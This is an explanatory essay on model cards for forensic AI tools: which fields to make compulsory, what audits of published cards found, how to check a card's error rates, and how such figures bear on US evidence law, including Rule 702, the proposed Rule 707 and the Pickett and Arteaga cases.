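None of the eight requires a decision threshold or a measure of uncertainty. The original template comes closest to covering everything a forensic reader needs, but its use is voluntary.

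### The smallest compulsory set

A long compulsory form encourages developers to fill boxes with phrases such as "multiple" and "unknown". Seven compulsory fields could be enough for a forensic card. Developers should be free to answer "not tested" but not to leave a field blank.

1. The version, the settings and the threshold in use, with the date of the last change. The error rates apply only to that combination.
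2. The task, the outcome the tool measures or predicts, and what a user may do with a result. How many errors are acceptable depends on this.
3. The test material, including its condition, the number of separate people or objects, how the testers knew the true answers, and any overlap with the training data. Without this, a reader can't judge whether the test resembles the case.
4. The number of times the tool gave each possible answer, separately for same-source and different-source items. Readers can then count inconclusive answers whichever way they prefer. A tool that reports likelihood ratios needs their full spread instead, including the strongest misleading ones.
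5. The same figures for each group and condition that the developer identified as important before the test. A court needs the figures closest to the case in front of it.
6. A 95% confidence interval for each main error rate, calculated in a way that allows for repeated tests on the same people. A result of no errors in 20 trials would otherwise look better than one error in 5,000.
7. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and where an independent expert can get the individual results. The other six fields are only as reliable as the people who filled them in.

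Leaving out training data is the hardest omission to justify. Its make-up can help explain why a tool fails one group, but developers often can't or won't disclose it, and a sound test on people who weren't in that data measures the failure even without that disclosure. Ethical considerations should stay in the template as an optional field, because a developer can satisfy a compulsory one just by stating good intentions.

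The National Physical Laboratory's report would fill most of these fields for the UK police face search, but the Home Office would have to add the threshold.

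## What published cards contain and how to check one

Researchers who have audited published model cards find that developers describe how they built a model far more often than where it fails. Nearly all the audited cards come from Hugging Face and cover general models for text and images, so they are only indirect evidence about forensic tools.

### What the audits found

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues searched 32,111 Hugging Face cards from October 2022 for keywords that indicate each section. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Developers who reported results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, with no breakdown by group.

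Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents by hand, most of them chosen because they used the model card format. Only 32% described uses to avoid, and fewer than 10% supported their statements about ethics with measurements. One of the better cards, for Nvidia's PeopleNet, warns that the program may not work properly in dark pictures or on objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. A more typical card describes its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a kind of language model), so a reader can't tell whether it suits news articles or social media posts.

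A section can also be filled in without anyone having thought about the model. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that 64,116 of 461,181 cards had a section on risks or limitations, and that 96% of those sections were exact copies of text in another card. There were only 2,672 different risk texts in total. Copying is reasonable when one model is a slightly altered version of another, but the copied text can't cover anything the alteration changed.

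Two newer audits found that more cards mention risks, but seldom in depth. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. Many also mentioned bias, limitations and safety, but few described them in detail. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage, which makes the cards hard to compare.

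*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models that anyone can run on their own computer. All but two had a card. The safety sections often gave general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone had tested for harm or what had gone wrong. Among these 500 models, download counts did not predict how thorough the documentation was, so readers can't rely on popularity instead of reading the card.

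| Audit | Cards or documents | What the auditors looked for | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111, from 2022 | Limitations section | 17% |
| Bhat and colleagues | 132, mostly following the format | Any discussion of bias or ethics | 35% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181, from 2024 | Section on risks or limitations | 14% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100, from 2025 | Any mention of bias and fairness | About 60% |
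| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded, from 2026 | Safety-specific content | 75% |

The two largest audits, which include obscure models, both found that fewer than one card in five discussed risks or limitations. The higher figures at the bottom of the table don't show that cards in general have improved, because the last audit covers only very popular models. It also relied on keywords, so a one-line warning could count.

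Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared model cards with 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics. They listed 43 things a card should explain and looked for them in ten actual cards, five of which earlier researchers had praised. All ten described the data, training and results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. None explained what affects the model's accuracy, although the original template has a section for such factors. Ten cards is a small sample, but the same omission would be a serious gap in a forensic card.

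### Do better templates help?

Bhat and colleagues tested whether reminders change what developers write. They built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software that many data scientists use to write code. It displays the card's sections beside the code, explains each one and warns the user if any are empty. They asked sixteen data scientists, half of them with the add-on, to improve a poor card that contradicted the code in three places.

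Three of the eight people with the DocML add-on wrote something about ethics, such as the model's use of race, and none of the eight without it did. This is weak evidence that DocML helped, because all three would have ended up in the DocML group 10% of the time even if it had no effect. Because of a technical fault, one of the three also had the add-on only at the end of the last task. DocML did not make the cards more accurate. Each person's card had three errors, and nobody corrected all three. The group with DocML corrected nine of its 24 errors, and the group without it corrected ten of 24.

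Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards increase downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while downloads of similar models without new cards did not change significantly. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as for the comparison models. Downloads also don't measure whether people chose more suitable models.

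In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied how people read cards. They built one that lets readers type in their own examples and see results for groups they define. Of 20 analysts with no formal training in machine learning, 18 found it easier to read and understand than an ordinary card. But the analysts always saw the ordinary card first, so they already knew something about the model when they reached the interactive one. In an earlier round of interviews, an expert thought a model did well on one group, then changed their mind after noticing how few examples the figure came from.

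Shorter documents also seem to help. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system, using either a short card on its risks and benefits or a full report. Developers, compliance experts and members of the public all finished faster and wrote better emails with the card. Rao and colleagues had 115 people choose between two AI models. Participants argued for their choice better and decided more cautiously with a structured risk report than with an ordinary model card.

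Readers may not ask where a number came from, even though it could be wrong. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* describes experiments with labels for an AI device used in cardiology. Information about regulatory approval, high performance and supervision by a doctor increased patients' trust the most. Patients cared less whether the validation was external or internal, so a developer could win their trust with a high figure from its own test.

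### Cards written by machines

Writing a card takes time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested two programs on 48 models. The first rearranges an existing card to fit the standard template. It put nearly everything in the right section, but typically lost 4.5% of the original information. The loss may be harmless, but it matters if the missing information is a warning, such as one against using the tool on blurred images.

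The second program writes a new card from a model's files and any associated research paper. Of its 48 cards, 26 were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. Some errors were citations that did not support the text, and others were speculation. Its cards were less faithful to the originals on caveats and recommendations than on plain facts.

On average, the generated cards scored about 0.9 for similarity in meaning to the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match. That score is a poor check on numbers, because two cards could be almost identical in meaning even if one gives a false positive rate of 0.1% and the other 1%. The 48 models were also popular and had long, detailed cards. Since research papers were the program's most useful source, it may do worse on an obscure model that has no paper.

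RiskRAG, the program that wrote the risk reports in Rao and colleagues' study, collects risks from the cards of similar models and from a database of 649 real incidents, then adapts them to the new model. These risks can remind a developer what to test, but they are not test results. Newer language models may make fewer mistakes, but they still can't report results for tests that haven't been run.

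### Objections and replies

Critics of model cards object that developers are grading themselves. Independent testing is the best answer, but the result also depends on which tasks the tester chooses. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) measured how often one language model used stereotyped words about Christian and Muslim men and women. The rate was above 5% for all four groups when the model continued stories, and below 5% for all four when it wrote personnel memos. If the limit were 5%, an honest tester who tried only one of these tasks could have passed or failed the same model, depending on the task.

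Vladimirova and colleagues propose "Fairness Cards", on which testers disclose the prompts, the scoring method and how they handled refusals. A model that refuses requests about one group more often than requests about another treats the groups unequally, and a tester who discards the refusals will miss this inequality. Forensic researchers face much the same problem with inconclusive answers.

Readers can also mistake a completed form for evidence of good testing. Mamirov and colleagues score companies on how fully they document their models, so a company could score well by describing a weak test in detail. One remedy is to tie each claim to a particular test. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format that does this for general-purpose AI models. For each ability, the developer gives the benchmark (a standard test), the metric, the score and how the tester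 prompted the model. Separate fields cover safety tests and assessments by outsiders, with the assessor's name and a link to the report.

Dhar and colleagues used published information to fill in an EvalCard for the language model Qwen3-4B-Base. It lists 11 results for knowledge, mathematics and other abilities, but has "N.A." in every field for safety and outside assessment. A reader can see those gaps at once, whereas a free-form card could have left the subjects out. The format has no separate fields for results by group, decision thresholds or confidence intervals, so a forensic laboratory would have to add them. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to name a team that handles challenges to their claims, publish deadlines for replies and correct confirmed errors.

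Cards also go out of date. According to Mamirov and colleagues, even major updates to a model rarely lead to a new card. Signed cards would help. The developer calculates a hash of the software file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), prints it on the card and signs the card digitally. A laboratory can then calculate the hash of its own copy and check that the card describes the same software. The signature shows who issued the card but doesn't verify its figures. The hash check also can't protect users of an online service, where the developer can change the software without their knowledge. Such a service should return a version number with every result, and the laboratory should regularly rerun a fixed set of test items.

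The hardest objection to answer is that full disclosure can help people evade a tool. If a card reports that a detector of AI-written text misses most passages paraphrased by another program, a cheat can use such a program to avoid detection. But teachers can learn from the same card not to treat a negative result as proof of honesty, and cheats can often discover the weakness by experimenting. The risk is small for some tools, such as a police face search, where a burglar gains little from knowing the threshold because he can't see what score the camera's picture of him will get.

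Where full disclosure would be dangerous, the developer can publish the error rates but withhold details that would help someone cause errors. Independent testers, regulators and defence experts could see those details under a confidentiality agreement. The card should state that the developer has withheld something and who can inspect it. Otherwise, a developer could easily cite security to hide a bad result.

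### How to check a card

Six checks will catch many of the faults described so far, and the first three need only the card and a calculator.

1. Match the version, settings and threshold on the card with those of the tool that produced the result.
2. Recompute each rate from its counts, and check that the denominator is the right one. Careful researchers also make slips. Liang and colleagues write that 44.2% of 74,970 models had cards, but 32,111 out of 74,970 is 42.8%, the figure they give in a caption. If a card has no counts, ask for them.
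3. Look for missing groups and conditions. Compare the intended use with the test data, and the list of factors that could matter with the list of results. When the card gives a total and all groups but one, subtraction gives the last.
4. Find out who ran the test, who chose the items and who paid.
5. Compare the results with independent ones from similar material. The National Physical Laboratory's figures, for instance, allow readers to estimate the threshold that the Home Office left out of its summary of the police face search.
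6. Ask for the result of every test item, with the true answer, the score and a code for each person. An expert can then regroup the results, try another threshold and see whether a few people account for most of the errors.

Here is an extract from an invented card with three faults:

> **Model details:** VoiceMatch 4.1, released in May 2026. **Intended use:** comparing an English-speaking suspect's voice with a recorded phone call, to give investigators a lead. **Threshold:** 0.70. **Evaluation data:** phone calls in English by 300 adults, none of whom were in the training data. We paid a university laboratory to test version 4.0 at this threshold on 1,800 same-speaker pairs and 1,200 different-speaker pairs. Every pair was two recordings of men or two of women. **Results:** 18 false matches (a false positive rate of 0.6%) and 90 missed matches (a false negative rate of 5%). **Results by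 group:** for men, 4 false matches in 800 different-speaker pairs (0.5%). Results for each pair are available on request.

The card is for version 4.1, but the laboratory tested version 4.0. The developer should run the same 3,000 pairs through the new version. If every score is identical, the old results still apply. If any score differs, the card needs new results.

The false positive rate is also wrong, because the developer divided the 18 false matches by all 3,000 pairs. Only the 1,200 different-speaker pairs can produce a false match, so the rate is 1.5%. The false negative rate is correct, since 90 out of 1,800 same-speaker pairs is 5%.

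The third fault is that the card has no results for women. Subtracting the men's figures from the totals leaves 14 false matches in 400 pairs, a rate of 3.5%, which is seven times the men's rate. In 1,000 comparisons between different women, an investigator should expect about 35 false matches, rather than the six calculated from the card's headline rate.

The card passes the check on who ran the test, because it names an outside laboratory and discloses the payment. No independent results exist for comparison, so the next step is to request the results for each pair. If two sisters with similar voices account for most of the 14 false matches, 3.5% is a poor estimate of the false match rate for unrelated women. If the errors involve many different women, investigators should not rely on a match between two women's voices at this threshold.

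## Using the card in a case and in court

A court has to decide about one piece of evidence, while the error rates on a model card are averages over many test items. To apply the card to a case, an analyst can describe the evidence, find test results from similar or harder material, decide whether the tool may be used on the evidence, and then report the tool's performance beside its result.

### A smudged fingermark

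Suppose a burglar leaves a smudged fingermark on a metal door handle. The laboratory has a program that compares marks with fingerprints and reports either a match or no match. According to its card, the program has a false positive rate of 1%, from 20 false matches in 2,000 different-source pairs. It also matched 950 of 1,000 same-source pairs. (These figures are invented, and every pair comes from different people, so the trials are independent.)

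The examiner should record the condition of the mark before running the program, including the number of clear minutiae and how much of the mark is smudged. An examiner who already knows that the program found a match may judge the mark to be clearer than it is.

The developer has supplied the result for every test pair, so the examiner can pick out the ones that resemble the case.

| Test pairs from different sources | Pairs | False matches | Rate | 95% interval |
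|---|---|---|---|---|
| All marks | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Blurred or smudged marks | 400 | 12 | 3% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| Smudged marks | 100 | 6 | 6% | 2.2% to 12.6% |
| Smudged marks on metal | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 26.5% |

The rate for smudged marks is six times the overall rate and much less certain. Its interval is about eleven times as wide, mainly because the developer tested only 100 smudged pairs, compared with 2,000 pairs overall. If the developer had tested 2,000 smudged pairs and found 120 false matches, the interval would have been about 5% to 7%.

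### Choosing the comparison subset

The last row of the table resembles the case most closely and has the best result, but its 12 trials are too few to tell us much. A program with an actual false positive rate of 6% would have about a 48% chance of making no errors in 12 trials. The second row has more data, but it probably understates the risk because it includes blurred marks, on which this program makes fewer false matches (6 in 300 pairs). The third row is the best choice unless there is good reason to think that metal makes false matches more likely.

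A feature should therefore define the subset only if earlier tests or a known mechanism suggest that it changes the error rate. The person who chooses the subset should not know the program's answer, since an examiner who wants to support a match could pick the row with no errors. When two subsets are equally defensible, the report can give both. A laboratory with plenty of data could instead fit a statistical model of how the error rate changes with each feature, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions.

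If every test mark was clearer than the one in the case, the examiner has no suitable subset of test results. The laboratory can then run a new test on smudged marks or decline to use the program.

### Deciding and reporting

The laboratory needs a rule for that decision before the case arrives. Suppose it may report a match only if the upper end of the interval for similar material is below 15%. Smudged marks would pass, with an upper end of 12.6%. The marks on metal would fail despite their perfect score, because a sample of only 12 leaves the interval too wide.

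The strength of the match also depends on how often the program finds true matches. If it matched 72 of 100 same-source pairs with smudged marks, the likelihood ratio is 72/6, or 12. For all marks together it is 95. The examiner could report the result like this:

> The program reported a match between the smudged mark on the door handle and the defendant's right index finger. In tests on similar marks, the program wrongly reported a match in 6 of 100 pairs from different people (95% interval 2% to 13%) and correctly reported one in 72 of 100 pairs from the same finger. A match is therefore about 12 times as probable if the defendant left the mark as if someone else did. The program's overall false positive rate of 1% comes mostly from clearer marks and should not be applied to this one.

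The choice of figures could change a verdict. If the other evidence leaves ten people, including the defendant, equally likely to have made the mark, a likelihood ratio of 95 would raise the probability that the defendant made it from 10% to 91%. The correct ratio of 12 would raise it only to 57%. Even that ratio is uncertain, since the interval for false matches alone gives a range of about 6 to 32.

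### What Rule 702 requires

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. According to the law firm BLBG (2026), the party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the court, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case. An expert who relies on software has to meet the same requirements for the software's output.

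Judges also use a list of questions from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its operation, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The Court did not set a maximum error rate or require a method to do well on every question.

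| Question | Where a card helps | What the court still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Will the evidence help? | Intended use | Whether the tool addresses the issue in dispute |
| Are the facts and data sufficient? | Evaluation data | The quality of the material in this case |
| Is the method reliable? | Metrics, quantitative analyses | How the software works |
| Did the expert apply it reliably to this case? | Factors, results by condition | What the analyst did |
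| Has anyone tested it? | Evaluation data | Any tests the developer left out |
| Have other scientists reviewed it? | Model details, which list papers | How thorough the reviews were |
| What is the error rate? | Quantitative analyses, threshold | The rate in this laboratory |
| Do standards control its operation? | Settings, uses to avoid | Whether the laboratory followed them |
| Do scientists accept it? | No field | Evidence from the field |

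In the fingermark case, a prosecutor could truthfully answer the error-rate question with 1%. A defence lawyer should point the judge to the 6% in the fourth row.

Many judges had treated the requirements of Rule 702 as matters for the jury to weigh. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), this led to a 2023 amendment that put the "more likely than not" standard into the text of the rule. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

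### The proposal for Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts. Which rule applies is less clear when a police officer who knows nothing about face recognition testifies that they ran a search and the software found the defendant. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes three years of research into whether the existing rules could deal with evidence from AI. The committee then proposed a new rule, Rule 707.

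The version released for comment in August 2025 required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

The committee had received no comments by its meeting on 5 November 2025. It held hearings on 15 and 29 January 2026 and closed the comment period on 16 February. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reports that lawyers were sceptical at the first hearing, which had five witnesses. Furman counts 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, leaving two unaccounted for. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda book for its May meeting (2026) gives a total of more than 70, presumably because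 some comments arrived late.

The Justice Department objected that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-oriented legal group, shared the rule's aims but argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. It also objected that "machine-generated" would include technology that isn't AI. Other critics wanted advance notice of AI evidence, standards separate from Rule 702's, or a requirement that an expert always testify.

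### The decisions of May and June 2026

On 7 May 2026 the committee considered three redrafts and preferred the middle one. Under that version, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced it, but "in exceptional circumstances" a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The redraft also requires reasonable notice, drops the exemption for simple instruments and replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". It defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans.

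The explanatory note attached to the redraft comes close to describing a model card. It tells judges to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand";
- what records the system keeps and whether someone else can reproduce the output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
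- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works.

The second item would lead a judge to the 6% in the fingermark example. Under the note, judges should usually exclude the output of systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that it has a low error rate, for instance through validation studies. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to publish a good test, since it could partly make up for an opaque model.

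The committee agreed that so many changes would require a second round of public comment, but it first wanted technology experts and lawyers to examine the draft at its autumn meeting. The Standing Committee, which must approve any publication, met on 3 and 4 June, but Rule 707 was on its agenda only for information.

### After the autumn meeting

U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees* lists the autumn meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston. LCJ, which represents corporate defendants, says in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the purpose of the accompanying symposium was to decide whether Rule 707 and a companion draft on deepfakes were needed at all. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing the prominent project".

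The committee does not appear to have formally abandoned the redraft, but the redraft has no legal force, and the 2025 text is no longer under consideration. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027 and the evidence committee on 14 April. Furman's committee expected a draft published in summer 2026 to take effect in December 2028 at the earliest, so one published in summer 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) likewise put the rule more than three years away.

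### Is such a rule needed?

The best argument for the rule is that a party should not be able to avoid Rule 702 by offering a program's output without an expert. A lawyer can cross-examine an expert about the error rate on smudged marks, but not a program, and an officer who only ran the program won't know the answer. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already offer output this way, especially in criminal cases. In its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the American College of Trial Lawyers supports the rule on the grounds that AI output often works like expert testimony.

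Opponents doubt that the problem is common. Testimony in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) called the committee's examples improbable, because a party would take a risk by offering such technical evidence without an expert. That expectation is reasonable in a well-funded civil case, but less reassuring in a criminal case where the defence lawyer has little time or money to challenge a face match.

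Some opponents also feared that a rule about evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to stop using experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this". The redraft answers much of the objection by ordinarily requiring an expert, but that expert only has to satisfy the judge. The note acknowledges that the jury might then see the output without hearing from the expert, and suggests that the judge warn jurors that AI makes mistakes.

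Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees that there is a gap but would fill it differently. He argues that no current rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. His article proposes treating statements by AI as hearsay, according to the abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. The rule currently covers only statements by people.

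Bellin's proposal has the advantage of excluding AI output by default, and judges already apply the hearsay rule every day. Furman's committee considered hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with AI. How well the proposal worked would depend largely on the exceptions to the rule. Several existing exceptions depend on the circumstances in which a person spoke or kept a record, which are little help in judging how often a program gives a false match. Under Rule 707, a judge would assess reliability directly, so a card would be more useful there. Bellin's proposal would be simpler for a judge to apply when an officer quotes a chatbot.

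### Pickett and the source code

A defendant may want to know whether the software contains mistakes, as well as how it performed in validation. Developers often refuse to show their source code because competitors could copy it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court had to decide between these interests.

Prosecutors charged Corey Pickett over a 2017 shooting in Jersey City and wanted to use DNA results from TrueAllele, one of the mixture programs discussed earlier. His lawyers asked for the source code. The company, Cybergenetics, offered to let them read it under supervision and take handwritten notes if they accepted $1 million in liability for any improper disclosure. Its founder, Mark Perlin, pointed out that the program had about 170,000 lines and estimated that a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years.

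The court held that when prosecutors rely on new software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the source code and related development documents, including test records, bug reports and change logs. Judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how a court order could protect the developer's secrets, and anything else particular to the case. Pickett won access under a protective order so that his experts could challenge the software at a hearing on its reliability. The court did not rule that TrueAllele was unreliable.

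Other courts have ruled the other way. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction based partly on TrueAllele, although the defence had never seen the code. The court held that the program was not a witness whom the defendant had a right to confront, and that he had been able to cross-examine Perlin.

### Arteaga and the face search

*State v. Arteaga* (2023), from the same New Jersey appeals court, concerned a face recognition match used as a lead rather than as trial evidence. After an armed robbery at a shop in 2019, New York police ran a face search on the security footage and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked out his photograph. The prosecution relied on the witnesses, so neither Rule 702 nor the proposed Rule 707 would have applied to the match, even in federal court.

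The search still mattered, because a witness is more likely to pick an innocent lookalike found by the software than an innocent stranger chosen at random. If the search returned the wrong person, it may also have caused the witnesses' mistake.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for details of the software, its error rates and source code, the original and edited photographs, the list of candidates, the database and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused. The appeals court reversed that decision and ordered prosecutors to provide the material, partly because the Constitution requires them to disclose evidence that could help the defence. The court reasoned that the technology was so new that nobody could tell whether the information would help Arteaga until his lawyers had seen it.

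### What a card can replace

A good card would have answered several of Arteaga's questions without a court order, but many others concern what happened in his case.

| What the defence may need | Can a card supply it? |
|---|---|
| Software version, threshold and error rates | Yes, if they match the version and settings in the case |
| Results for similar people and images | Yes, if the developer tested them |
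| The original picture and any edits | No, they are in the case file |
| Every candidate, with scores and ranks | No, they are in the search record |
| The analyst's training and reasons | No, they come from the police or laboratory |
| Bug reports and change logs | Only in summary |
| Source code | No |

Testing is a better way than reading source code to find out how often a program fails on smudged marks, so a developer may argue that good validation makes the code unnecessary. But tests can easily miss a fault that affects few cases. If a bug alters one result in 1,000, a test of 300 samples has a 74% chance of never triggering it. In 2016 a defence expert who had obtained the code for New York City's own DNA program found a function that dropped data from some calculations and did not appear in the published description.

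Trade secrecy is also a much weaker reason for withholding test results than for withholding code, because a competitor can't rebuild a program from its false positive rate on four-person mixtures. If individual results contain DNA profiles or photographs, a court can restrict who sees them, as the New Jersey court did with TrueAllele's code.

A card can also help a defendant obtain the information it leaves out. Under *Pickett*, the defence has to show a particular need and make a specific request. A lawyer can do both much more easily by pointing to a missing result for smudged marks, or to a version number that differs from the one in the laboratory's report.
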